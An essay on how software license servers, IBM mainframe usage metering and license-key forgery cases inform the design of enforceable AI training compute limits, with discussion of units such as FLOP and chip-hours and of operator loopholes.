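# What software license servers and usage meters teach about enforcing AI compute limits

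## How license servers work and why they resemble AI compute limits

A license server is a program on a customer's network that grants or refuses permission to run licensed software and counts the permissions in use. Makers of engineering software have used license servers since the late 1980s to hold customers to the number of users they paid for. The best-known product is FlexNet Publisher, which came out in 1988 under the name FLEXlm. The software maker sets the user limit, but the license server runs on a computer the customer owns and administers.

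Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would put data centers in a similar position. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialized chips, and several researchers have suggested capping that arithmetic with software or circuits inside the data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, finds that the technology does not yet meet the standard a government would need. Software vendors, however, have used license managers to handle a smaller version of the problem for almost four decades.

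### What floating licenses solved

The simplest software license, called a node-locked license, is valid for one machine. It works well for someone who runs the same program all day, but badly for a firm where 300 engineers each need an expensive program for an hour or two a week. That firm must either buy 300 licenses that mostly sit idle, or buy a few and have the engineers take turns at the machines that have them.

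A floating license belongs to a shared pool. If a firm buys 50 of them, any engineer on the network can use one as long as fewer than 50 are in use. The 51st person is refused and has to wait. Fifty licenses can serve several hundred occasional users this way. GLOBEtrotter Software's *Welcome to FLEXlm*, the manual for the early versions of the product, describes this sharing as the main benefit for users and adds that administrators can control who runs the program and where.

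Floating licenses require a running count of how many are in use, while node-locked licenses can work without one. When a node-locked license has no count attached, the program only needs to check the license file, which is the publisher's signed record of what the customer may use. But if a customer has a pool of 50 floating licenses, some program has to track how many are in use.

### One checkout, step by step

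In FlexNet, the license server consists of two programs. The license server manager, lmgrd, handles first contact with the engineering program and keeps the second program, the vendor daemon, running. The vendor daemon counts licenses ("daemon" is the Unix word for a program that runs in the background). Revenera, which now sells FlexNet, explains in *License Server* that each publisher supplies its own vendor daemon, so a customer with software from five publishers runs five. FlexNet's other parts are the license file and a module of FlexNet code that the publisher builds into the engineering program.

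Before anyone can use the software, the customer's administrator picks a machine to act as the server and sends the publisher its host ID, an identifier that ties the license file to that machine. The publisher sends back a license file. The administrator installs it and starts lmgrd, which starts the vendor daemon. When an engineer then opens the program, a checkout follows, meaning a request for one unit of the allowance. GLOBEtrotter Software describes the exchange in six steps:

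1. The license module inside the program finds the license file and reads from it the name of the server machine and the port on which lmgrd is listening.
2. The program connects to lmgrd and names the vendor daemon it needs.
3. lmgrd works out where that vendor daemon is running and sends the address back.
4. The program connects to the vendor daemon and requests a license.
5. The vendor daemon looks in its memory to see whether any licenses are free, and sends a grant or a denial.
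6. The license module in the program acts on the answer, and the feature opens or stays shut.

When the engineer closes the program, the license goes back to the pool and somebody else can have it.

Two features of this sequence matter for AI. First, no step involves contacting the publisher, whose role ended when it issued the license file. Second, the vendor daemon only sends an answer, and a module inside the engineer's copy stops the program from running if the answer is a denial. The code that compares use with the allowance is therefore separate from the code that stops the work, and both are on the customer's machines.

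The count is also lost when the server restarts. Revenera's *License Server Manager “lmgrd”* says that neither lmgrd nor the vendor daemon keeps any record of earlier checkouts after a restart, and presents this as an advantage because the server always starts in a known state. Publishers who want a lasting record have to add it themselves. Losing the count does little harm when the limit is on simultaneous users, because programs that are still running will normally reconnect and regain their licenses, which restores the count. How long they may run without contact depends on repeated messages called heartbeats and on grace periods, the time for which work may continue after contact is lost. A cap on the total computation in a training run could not rely on a count kept this way, because a restart would erase the computation already counted.

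The customer's administrator can reserve licenses for particular people or groups, move and copy the license file, change the server's name or port, and set up three servers so that licensing survives the failure of any one. But changing any of the data from which the publisher computed the file's license key, including the host ID, invalidates the file.

### From FLEXlm to FlexNet Publisher

GLOBEtrotter Software and Highland Software developed FLEXlm in 1988, and GLOBEtrotter acquired Highland's rights in 1994. Macrovision, a copy-protection company, bought GLOBEtrotter in 2000 and later renamed the product FLEXnet. In April 2008 Macrovision sold its software unit for about $200 million to the private equity firm Thoma Cressey Bravo, which relaunched it as Acresso Software. Acresso became Flexera Software in 2009, and since 2020 Flexera's division for software suppliers has been called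 Revenera. The original developers wrote a competitor, the Reprise License Manager, in 2006.

The architecture has survived these changes of ownership. FlexNet Publisher still has a license server manager, a vendor daemon for each publisher and a license file. Revenera is still changing the license check, and its announcement of the 2026 R1 release lists stricter validation of the network addresses from which programs request licenses.

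GLOBEtrotter Software claimed that more than 2,000 software vendors used its product by the time of version 7.0. That is the seller's own figure, but other companies' documents confirm that the product is used in engineering. Synopsys, which makes chip design software, hosts Revenera's *FlexNet Publisher 2023 R2 (11.19.4) License Administration Guide* on its website. The release notes in Ansys' *Licensing* show that the simulation company moved its license manager to a newer FlexNet version for its 2026 R1 release, and SOLIDWORKS's *FlexNet Publisher License Management* confirms that network licenses for its mechanical design program also run on FlexNet. Large simulations often run on computing clusters, so high-performance computing centers use license servers too, alongside hardware that has a good deal in common with an AI data center. The programs are expensive and the customers are mostly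 companies with legal departments and reputations, which makes these customers a better comparison for AI developers than teenagers copying video games.

### Counting, capping and reporting

A license server has three separate jobs, which are counting, capping and reporting. To count, the vendor daemon records how many licenses are out and who has them. To cap a customer at 50 licenses, it refuses the 51st request. Reporting means giving somebody a record of what happened, and in FlexNet it is optional. The customer turns on the report log, which is a file for Revenera's own license-management product. A publisher can therefore cap use at 50 for years without learning whether the customer needed 12 licenses or turned people away every morning. Publishers who wanted to know more had to add something, such as phone-home telemetry, which the software sends to its publisher over the internet.

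AI proposals combine these jobs in other ways. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has performance counters that track its arithmetic operations, as Ansari notes. They only count, and turning them into a cap would take extra logic and a maximum value set by a license. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes nearly the reverse of FlexNet. Each AI company would log every job it runs, in hours of chip time, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. This system would count and report in great detail, but no machine would stop when a total got too high. Any restraint would come from the company's own decisions and from the consequences of a bad or false disclosure.

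Ansari divides the field a little differently, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring is close to counting, and enforcement includes capping. Verification, proving that a claim about compute is true, has no equivalent in the six steps of a checkout. The publisher relies on the vendor daemon running as written, which may be good enough when the risk is a few unpaid seats of a design program but is much harder to accept when the limit is meant to protect public safety.

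### Compute limits and operator-side enforcement

The usual unit for AI training is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP is one calculation with floating-point numbers, which are the computer's version of scientific notation, a string of digits with a scale attached. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines the term a bit more widely, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measures an amount of work, but people often confuse it with operations per second, which is a speed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used a speed of more than 10^20 operations per second, along with a minimum network bandwidth, to identify large computing clusters for reporting. The AI Act uses an amount, 10^25 FLOP. A cluster that sustained 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or just under 28 hours.

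A compute limit caps how much computation an operator (whoever owns or runs the machines) may perform. The cap could be measured in FLOP, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or clock cycles. Under operator-side enforcement, software or hardware in the operator's possession applies the cap. In one such proposal, Offline Licensing, an AI chip would stop working unless it held an unused signed license for a stated amount of use.

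This leaves out several ways of restricting computation. Export controls restrict who can buy a chip but do nothing to it after the sale. A cloud company can enforce a limit by cutting off a customer, because the customer doesn't hold the machines. But if a regulator limits how much computation the cloud company may sell to one developer, the company becomes the operator, and the regulator, like a software publisher, has to enforce a limit on machines that someone else holds. Regulators face the same problem directly with large developers that run their own data centers.

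### What the law requires in December 2026

The legal provision that most resembles a compute limit is a threshold in *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission edition, July 2026). A general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. This presumption puts the model in a class that the Act labels as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in that class by decision, and it can change the threshold.

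A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met the threshold or will meet it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer can argue at the same time that the model doesn't belong in the class, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties that come with the class don't apply. Otherwise, the developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has the full list. The Commission has been able to enforce these requirements with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

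None of these duties caps training compute. A developer that meets them may train with ten or a hundred times the threshold, and the leading ones seem to have done so. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, but gives no source for the number. The Act also leaves developers to measure their own compute. Ansari found that the European, American and British approaches all depended on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. This is like software licensing without a license server, where the customer tells the publisher how many people are using the program.

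President Trump ended even the US reporting rule when he revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarizes several bills that were before Congress in September 2026. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let a federal judge suspend a model on similar grounds, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The trigger in each of these proposals is danger, and none mentions a quantity of computation. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September compels nothing, according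 to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former negotiator of binding national-security agreements. Washington was discussing a 10^25 FLOP threshold at the start of December, but EconoTimes describes it as a cutoff for who must follow safety rules, which would make it a trigger like the European one.

There is no known binding cap on training compute as of December 2026. The evidence for this is good for the EU and US federal law, but thin for US states, South Korea and China, where a cap could exist without having drawn much attention. Some proposals for international agreements do include caps in FLOP, some with automatic shutoff, and the record of software licensing can help judge those proposals.

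### Matching the parts

The parts of the two systems correspond as follows. The word "issuer" covers whoever sets and signs the allowance.

| Role | Engineering software | AI compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Software publisher | Regulator or chip maker |
| Operator | Customer with its own network | Data-center operator |
| Allowance | For example, 50 simultaneous users | An amount of FLOP, chip-hours or clock cycles |
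| Record of the allowance | License file | Signed compute license |
| What the record is valid for | Server machine with a given host ID | A particular chip or cluster |
| Request | Checkout by a program | Request to start or continue a computing job |
| Counter | Vendor daemon's memory | Counters on the chip, or the operator's job logs |
| The check | Vendor daemon and the module inside the program | Circuit or firmware on the chip, or software that schedules jobs |
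| Report | Optional log that the customer turns on | Regular disclosure, as Dean and Larsen propose |
| Legal basis | License agreement | Statute, treaty or condition of sale; no binding cap known |

The first row leaves out a difference between software publishers and regulators. A publisher writes the program, so it can build the check into the product, and a customer has to tamper with the product to remove it. A regulator doesn't write the training code, and the developer who does can rewrite it at any time. A chip maker is in a much better position than a regulator because it makes the hardware that every training run has to use. This is a large part of why so many proposals for operator-side enforcement put the check in hardware.

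Even if the chip itself checks the compute limit, the data-center operator still has the chip. In a FlexNet installation, the customer's administrator chooses the server, installs the license file, and can start and stop the vendor daemon. The program that enforces a refusal runs on an engineer's computer. A data-center operator would have at least that much control over a compute limit, because it owns the chips, powers them, loads their software and decides who enters the building.

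## Choosing what to count

Every license states its allowance in some unit, and customers save money by doing more of whatever that unit doesn't count. A firm with 50 floating licenses has to pay more for a 51st simultaneous user, but nothing extra if its 50 engineers work through the night. Anyone who writes a compute limit also has to choose a unit. That choice comes before deciding how to secure the meter, because even a well-protected meter lets unwanted work through if it measures the wrong quantity.

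### What users, machines and cores leave uncounted

A license for simultaneous users roughly counts the people working in a program at once. The vendor daemon records one checkout whether an engineer spends ten minutes on a drawing or starts a simulation that runs on a cluster overnight. This suits a publisher whose program is most valuable while someone is actively using it. It is a poor measure of computation, so some simulation companies charge separately for the processor cores a large job uses.

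A node-locked license counts machines. Colleagues can take turns at the machine, and the customer can get more work from the same number of licenses by buying faster hardware. The host ID limits this a little, since a new machine needs a new license file, so the publisher finds out about the replacement.

Per-core licenses follow the size of a machine more closely. A core is one of the independent computing units in a processor, and the license fee is the same whether a core is slow or fast, idle or busy. Customers can save money by buying fewer, faster cores. If the license covers only the main processor, they can also move heavy arithmetic to a graphics chip at no extra license fee.

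IBM went further with its mainframes, the large computers that many banks and other companies use to process transactions. Under IBM's full-capacity pricing, the charge for a program depends on IBM's rating of the entire machine. Customers can't lower the bill by rearranging their work, because the charge doesn't depend on it. But a customer with a half-idle mainframe pays as much as one with an equally rated busy mainframe, and buying hardware for next year's growth raises this year's software bill. IBM's alternative is sub-capacity pricing, which is based on measured use.

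### How IBM meters a mainframe

IBM measures capacity in MSUs (millions of service units). IBM's *Planning for Sub-Capacity Pricing* (2024), a manual for customers, defines the MSU as a unit for pricing software, not a measurement of hardware. A machine can have one MSU rating as hardware and another for software charges. IBM therefore decides how many MSUs each model of machine counts as.

Customers usually divide a mainframe into logical partitions, each of which runs its own operating system. Every five minutes, the system recalculates each partition's average MSU use over the previous four hours, as IBM (2024) explains in a blog post. The average smooths out short bursts. IBM's *Using the Sub-Capacity Reporting Tool* (2024) gives an example in which use climbs from 35 MSUs to 50 and falls back to 40 over 12 hours, while the four-hour average never rises above 47.

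The bill for a program depends on the highest average of the month, added up across all the partitions where the program was running. In the planning manual's main example, partition 1 runs the message system IBM MQ and the database IMS. Partition 2 runs the transaction system CICS and the database Db2. Both use the operating system z/OS. The four-hour averages, in MSUs, look like this:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 719 | Hour 720 |
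|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition 1 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Partition 2 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Both together | 130 | 135 | 125 | 125 | 115 |

IBM bills z/OS at 135 MSUs, the two partitions' combined peak in hour 2. Their separate peaks add up to 140, but they fell in different hours. IBM bills CICS and Db2 at 80, and IBM MQ and IMS at 60. It rates the whole machine at 184 MSUs, so the customer pays for over a quarter less z/OS capacity than under full-capacity pricing.

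This unit does not measure the program's own share of the work, since Db2's bill depends on everything that runs in its partition. It also does not measure total use. A customer that reaches 135 MSUs once pays the same as one that stays at 135 for all 720 hours, and any job that fits under the existing peak adds nothing to the bill. A regulator could not use a meter like this to cap the total computation in a training run, because an operator could train for as long as it liked at a modest rate. IBM now also sells a plan called Tailored Fit Pricing, one version of which charges for the total MSUs consumed in a year.

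### Reports and capacity caps

The customer runs the meter: its systems write usage records, and once a month it feeds them into a free IBM program that produces a report. The reporting period starts on the second day of the month, and the customer has to send the report to IBM by the ninth of the following month. If no report arrives, IBM charges for the machine's full capacity that month. Because a missing report costs the customer money, IBM doesn't have to prove what the customer did.

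Customers must keep the underlying records for at least six months and explain any gaps in them. IBM doesn't accept the explanation that a partition was only a "sandbox" for systems programmers. Customers may exclude exceptional use, such as when a faulty program gets stuck in a loop, and IBM normally trusts their judgment about what counts as exceptional. But each machine also sends data to IBM every week, and IBM compares this data with the reports when it audits a customer. IBM will probably call a customer that repeatedly overrides the measured figures.

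A customer can also cap its own use by setting a "defined capacity" for a partition. When the four-hour average rises above that figure, the operating system slows the partition until the average falls back, which IBM calls soft capping. Because the cap responds to an average, it acts late, and the average can keep rising for a while after the slowdown starts. IBM then bills the customer only up to the cap.

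The same rule applies to groups of partitions. In one of IBM's examples, a partition capped at 28 MSUs uses 30, while its neighbor uses 45. IBM first counts the capped partition as 28, which brings the pair to 73. The group is capped at 70, so IBM bills a program that runs in both partitions at 70. IBM can overlook small excesses like these because the cap exists to protect the customer's budget. A regulator could not treat a compute limit this way, since the operator would keep whatever the excess computation had produced.

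### Processors that did not count

IBM mainframes can also contain specialty processors, which run only certain kinds of work. IBM announced the zAAP, for Java and XML programs, in 2004 and the zIIP, for some database work, in 2006. According to Burt's *IBM Hits Back At Neon Mainframe Lawsuit*, IBM hoped to attract newer kinds of software to the mainframe, so it priced them low. The Register's *Neon updates zPrime mainframe accelerator* reported in June 2010 that specialty processors cost about a quarter as much as ordinary ones and carried no metered software charges.

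IBM built this exemption into the meter. The four-hour average covers only general-purpose processors, and IBM tells customers that adding specialty processors can lower the average for every program in a partition.

In mid-2009, Neon Enterprise Software of Austin, Texas, began selling zPrime, which stretched the exemption by moving ordinary work from the metered processors to the specialty ones. Taft (2011), in *NEON Settles Mainframe Software Lawsuit with IBM*, quotes a press release in which Neon promised savings of 20 percent or more on annual mainframe hardware and software costs. A year after the launch, Neon claimed that a new version could move up to 90 percent of CICS transactions and virtually all Db2 work. These are the seller's own figures, but customers had reason to listen, since a single mainframe processor could cost $700,000. Neon said that more than 50 customers had expressed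 interest and that some were testing the product.

### Neon against IBM

IBM warned customers that using zPrime, Neon's product, would break their contracts. On December 14, 2009, Neon sued IBM in federal court in Texas over what Neon called false and disparaging claims about zPrime (Burt 2009, *Neon Sues IBM Over Mainframe Business*).

Neon argued that IBM's contracts did not restrict the work customers could run on the specialty processors, and that IBM was now trying to impose a limit on processors it had already sold. It also said the specialty processors were nearly identical to the expensive ones. Neon's chief executive, Lacy Edwards, said lawyers had reviewed the contracts to make sure zPrime would not violate them.

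Neon also accused IBM of anticompetitive behavior and complained to the European Union. In February 2010 Neon amended its lawsuit to allege at least nine instances of threats or coercion against customers. *Neon Amends IBM Mainframe Complaint* (Burt, 2010) reports Neon's allegation that Federal Express and Experian decided against zPrime because of threats from IBM. Neon argued that customers gave in because they depended on IBM for their most important systems and had no alternative.

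IBM answered with a counterclaim on January 27, 2010. It said that its contracts specified which work could run on specialty processors and that Neon could make money only by persuading customers to break those contracts. IBM compared Neon to a technician who takes a fee to rig a cable box so the owner can watch premium channels without paying the cable company. It alleged copyright infringement, false advertising and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against circumventing technical protections. IBM also alleged that Neon, itself a mainframe customer, was breaking its own license by running zPrime.

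Much of the dispute was about what a customer gets when it buys a processor. Neon treated the specialty processor as hardware that the owner could use as it pleased. In IBM's view, a customer who paid the low price was permitted to run only a list of tasks, even though the circuits could do more.

No jury decided the question. By late May 2011, IBM had dropped its claims under copyright law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act but was still suing for breach of contract. On May 24, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed one of Neon's defenses in *Neon Enterprise Software, LLC v. International Business Machines Corporation*. IBM's customer agreement, which Neon had signed, banned "reverse assembly", which means translating a program's machine code back into a form people can read. Neon argued that federal law permitted it anyway. The judge held that copyright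 law did not override a private contract, and added that he would not rescue two sophisticated companies from a bargain either might regret.

The companies settled a week later. Trial was so near that Neon had already proposed jury instructions, according to *Neon Pulls Disputed Software, Ends Suit Against IBM* (Vanderford, 2011). A permanent injunction required Neon to take zPrime off the market, end its customers' licenses and give IBM the source code once customers had stopped using the software. Neither company paid the other as part of the settlement. However, Neon had to pass on to IBM any licensing revenue it still received from zPrime customers, according to *IBM and Neon Enterprises Settlement*, a notice by Compass Lexecon, the consultancy whose economists worked for IBM.

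In the settlement announcement that Taft quotes, Neon said the court had ruled that only work expressly authorized by IBM could run on specialty processors. The ruling effectively put an end to zPrime, but because Neon had agreed to the injunction, it carries less weight as a precedent than a judgment after a contested trial would have.

Within two months of the settlement, IBM also asked the court to let it use confidential documents from the case to collect charges from companies that had used zPrime. Neon objected that IBM could get the same information by auditing its customers. According to Courthouse News, the judge let IBM employees use the zPrime customer list and other documents to collect charges that IBM alleged were outstanding. IBM's request suggests that its monthly reports did not readily show which customers had moved work off the meter.

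### A meter on one resource moves work to another

IBM had relied on this effect when it made Java work cheap. zPrime extended the same price difference to work that IBM still wanted to charge for.

IBM relied on rules about what may run on the specialty processors instead of counting them, and its four-hour average still left them out in 2024. Terms that IBM (2012) issued a year after the settlement list the authorized uses of each type of processor. A general-purpose processor may run any program, but a zIIP may run only the listed kinds of work, and sometimes only a share of it, such as up to 60 percent of the processing for certain Db2 requests. Any attempt to circumvent IBM's technical controls voids all the authorized uses for that machine. The terms do not mention zPrime, but they would have made it very hard for Neon to argue that the contracts did not address what could run on the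 specialty processors.

The rules worked for IBM because every mainframe customer had a contract with IBM and depended on it. IBM could also sue Neon because Neon was a single company with a public product. An AI developer that moved work off a compute meter would probably use its own engineers and would have no reason to advertise what it had done.

Nvidia sells expensive chips for data centers and cheaper ones for gaming. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that some customers have bought large numbers of gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Doing this could save them money or let them avoid products subject to export controls. A compute limit that counted only data-center chips would give operators another reason to do the same.

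### FLOP, chip-hours and clock cycles

FLOP, the unit in the EU's AI Act, is the most direct measure of the arithmetic in a training run. But the Act's definition covers only operations that involve floating-point numbers, and AI chips can also calculate with integers. A developer that shifted part of its training to integer arithmetic would lower its FLOP total without doing less computation. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 avoided this gap by setting its reporting threshold for models at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

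FLOP totals are also hard to observe from outside. A developer can calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data. An auditor without those details has to estimate it from the number of chips, the hours they ran and their probable speed.

Chip-hours are much easier to check, since an auditor can count the chips and check the dates. But a new chip can do far more computation in an hour than an old one, and engineers can get more out of the same hour by keeping the chip busier. They can also use lower-precision arithmetic. BF16, a common number format in AI training, stores each number in 16 bits. FP8 uses eight, and a chip can process about twice as many FP8 numbers in the same time. Switching from BF16 to FP8 therefore gives a developer about twice as many operations under a chip-hour limit, but no more under a FLOP limit if FLOP are counted accurately, because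 an operation counts the same in either format.

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could meter and sign a count of cycles, and Offline Licensing could use the same count to decide when a license runs out. Speeding up the clock lets an operator do more computation per chip-hour, but not per cycle. Cycle counts share most of the other weaknesses of chip-hours, and the amount of computation in a cycle still varies. At an assumed clock speed of 1.83 billion cycles a second, an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 540,000 operations per cycle in BF16 and about 1.1 million in FP8, and it performs none while waiting for data.

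### Converting FLOP into chip-hours

Converting chip time into an amount of computation requires the chip's peak speed and its utilization, which is the share of that peak that the training run achieves.

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion BF16 operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) for "dense" calculations. Its brochures also print a number twice as high, which applies only when the chip can skip half of the calculations because the values are zero. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, one H100 performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. Reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.0 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

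The table repeats the calculation for FP8 and for the B200, from Nvidia's next generation of chips. All rows assume dense arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

| Chip and format | Peak, TFLOP/s | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | FLOP in 7.0 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 7.0 million | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 3.5 million | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| B200, BF16 | 2,250 | 3.1 million | 2.3 × 10^25 |
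| B200, FP8 | 4,500 | 1.5 million | 4.6 × 10^25 |

If an issuer set a limit of 7.0 million chip-hours assuming H100s and BF16, the limit would allow more than four times the intended FLOP once the operator switched to B200s and FP8. The real gain would often be smaller, because faster arithmetic tends to leave chips waiting for data, which lowers utilization. But operators can also improve utilization, and raising it from 40 to 50 percent would add a quarter to the FLOP on the same hardware.

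The B200 can also calculate with four-bit numbers at twice its FP8 speed. The issuer would have to decide how to count these four-bit operations, whether or not a developer can train a good model with them.

### Which work and whose chips

Any of the three units also needs a scope. If the limit applies to each training run or each data center, an operator can split a large job into parts that each stay under the limit. O'Gara and colleagues list this among the likely attacks on compute reporting and note that developers could spread the work across several data centers or cloud companies. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the 7.0 million chip-hours, each would see only about 1.8 million. Splitting a run slows it down because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but AI developers already have strong commercial reasons to train across several sites and are working to reduce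 the slowdown.

One of IBM's pricing plans partly addresses this by treating all of a customer's eligible mainframes in a country as one machine. IBM can do this because it knows which customer has each mainframe. A regulator would need a similar register of AI chips and their owners, and the power to add up one developer's use across cloud companies. O'Gara and colleagues expect splitting to be less of a problem for licenses on individual chips, since each chip would use up its own license wherever it was.

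Exempting some kinds of work creates a different loophole. A regulator might want to limit training but not inference, the everyday running of finished models. Inference would then be exempt, like Java on IBM's specialty processors, and operators would have a reason to pass training off as inference. Dean and Larsen's proposal, in which companies sort their jobs by purpose, depends on accurate labels. O'Gara and colleagues warn that operators could change the pattern of a job to keep software from classifying it as AI training. Counting all work on all large AI chips would be safer, but ordinary users of AI services would then compete with training for the same allowance.

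### A unit that is hard to game

The most workable unit for operator-side enforcement is probably the chip-hour, weighted by a rating for each chip model, much as IBM rates its mainframes in MSUs. The law could still state the limit in FLOP, and the issuer would publish the ratings. If the issuer rated each chip at its peak dense throughput in its fastest number format, operators could still get more computation from their allowance by lowering precision or raising utilization, but they could not exceed the legal limit by doing so, because each chip would already be counted at its maximum.

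That protection can hold operators far below the legal limit. An H100 running in FP8 at full speed performs about 7.1 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so at that rate a limit of 10^25 FLOP equals 1.4 million chip-hours. An operator that trained in BF16 at 40 percent utilization would use up those chip-hours after only 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of what the law permits. The issuer could grant more chip-hours to operators that supply good evidence of how their chips are running, just as IBM charges for full capacity unless the customer sends a report.

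## Issuing an allowance that cannot be forged or copied

Once an issuer has chosen a unit, it has to record the allowance and give the record to the operator. The operator keeps the record on its own machines and could gain a lot by raising a number in it or using it twice. Software publishers eventually found a good defense against altered license files, but they still struggle to stop customers from using a genuine file on more machines than it covers.

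### Reading a license file

A FlexNet license file is a short text file that anyone can open. A sample in Revenera's 2023 guide lets ten people at a time use a feature called f1 until the end of 2020. The table lists the sample's main fields and what each prevents, based partly on the error messages in the *FLEXlm End Users Guide* (2002).

| Field | Sample value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
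| Feature | f1 | Use of a feature the customer has not licensed |
| Version | 1.000 | Use of a release the license does not cover |
| Count | 10 | An 11th simultaneous user |
| Expiry date | 31-dec-2020 | Use after that date |
| Host ID | 17007ea8 | Use of the file on a different server |
| Signature | A string of characters | Changes to any of the fields above |

If a customer changes the count from 10 to 100, the signature no longer matches the other fields and the software rejects the license. The contents list of Revenera's 2026 R1 guide still has sections on the same parts of the file.

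A publisher can leave out some of these restrictions by writing "permanent" instead of an expiry date, or "ANY" instead of a host ID, which ties the license to no machine. Revenera warns against serving uncounted licenses with the host ID set to "ANY", because the signatures on those licenses don't cover the server's host ID. A regulator would probably face pressure to be lenient in similar ways, since issuing one license for a whole cluster is much less work than issuing 100,000 licenses for single chips.

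### From shared secrets to public keys

Early license files had much weaker protection. They carried a license key, which GLOBEtrotter's *Introduction to FLEXlm* describes as a hexadecimal number of 12 or 20 characters used to detect changes to the text. Short keys were practical at the time because, according to a 1999 article from the software company BASIS, publishers could send them by e-mail or fax, or pass them on verbally.

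The publisher computed the key from the license text and secret numbers. To check the key, the customer's copy of the software had to repeat the calculation, so it needed the same numbers. Cryptographers call this a symmetric scheme. Anyone who found the numbers in the software or guessed them could write a valid license for any number of users.

GLOBEtrotter thought guessing was impractical. In an early FAQ, it assumed that an attacker could test 4 billion possibilities a minute, which it considered extremely optimistic. At that rate, the search would take about 2 billion minutes on average, or 3,800 years. But 1,000 computers that each tested 4 billion possibilities a second would need only a little over three weeks. Revenera's *Certificate license signatures in FlexNet Publisher* now describes the old keys as "easily brute forced", meaning that a computer can find them by trying one possibility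 after another.

A public-key signature removes the secret from the customer's copy. The publisher signs the license with a private key that it keeps to itself. The software checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. Revenera's note lists public-key signatures for FlexNet programs from version 7.1, and Macrovision's *FLEXnet Licensing Versions* dates that version to August 2000. Version 8.1, released in January 2002, added an improved form.

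Publishers did not have to use the new signatures, and FlexNet's standard license module could still check the old kind. Revenera knows of several cases in which someone altered a program to accept an old-style signature. The forger could then produce counterfeit license files in large numbers without breaking the new signatures.

Revenera's solution is a module that can check only public-key signatures, so it rejects the weak keys. The module requires version 10.8.6 or later, and Macrovision dates version 10.8 to April 2005, so publishers waited nearly five years, if not longer, for it. Revenera still supports one older two-signature arrangement because customers run programs that need it.

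The issuer of a compute limit would face the same difficulty with chips. Chips stay in use for years, and operators will want old licenses to keep working after the issuer improves the format. But a chip that accepts two formats is only as secure as the weaker one. The issuer should decide how it will retire a format before it releases the first version.

### The program that reads the file

A signature shows that the publisher wrote the license file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not protect the program that reads the file. That program contains the public key and runs on the customer's machine, so a customer who can alter the program can substitute another key or remove the check. GLOBEtrotter said it did not claim FLEXlm was tamper-proof.

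It also matters where the public key is stored. A licensing standard from The Open Group, a standards body, allows the license certificate to contain the publisher's public key. According to the standard, this simple scheme can detect "naive" tampering. A more careful forger could replace the key along with the signature.

Vendors were still suing over counterfeit keys two decades after FlexNet introduced public-key signatures. In January 2021 Synopsys sued the University of Rhode Island, which had licensed its chip design software since 2006. Synopsys' *Complaint for Violation of Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2021) alleges that university employees used counterfeit license keys more than 135,000 times on at least two workstations, starting around November 2020. Synopsys also alleged that the keys allowed unlimited use of virtually all its tools, but it did not explain how anyone had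 made the keys.

These are one side's allegations, but they illustrate how much a forger can gain. A forger can set any limit it likes, whereas a customer who misreports its use might exceed a limit by 10 or 20 percent.

### Host IDs that the owner can change

Copying is harder to prevent than forgery, because a copied license file has a valid signature. The main protection is the host ID, but the customer owns the machine that supplies it.

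FlexNet often uses a machine's Ethernet address, also called a MAC address, as the machine's host ID. This six-byte number identifies a network connection, but Revenera warns that it isn't always stable. A laptop can lose an address when undocked, and VPN software may generate a new address each time it starts. A machine's owner can also change the address on purpose.

This happened in *Synopsys v. Innogrit*, according to the Internet Cases summary *DMCA injunction against company accused of importing Iranian cracking tools*. Innogrit had a license to use Synopsys software in China, and Synopsys accused it of getting around the license protections to use the software in California. The federal court for the Northern District of California found that Innogrit had manually changed the network addresses of 11 computers in the United States, which let it circumvent the protections. The court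 also pointed to evidence that Innogrit had obtained a license key generator from a Chinese website.

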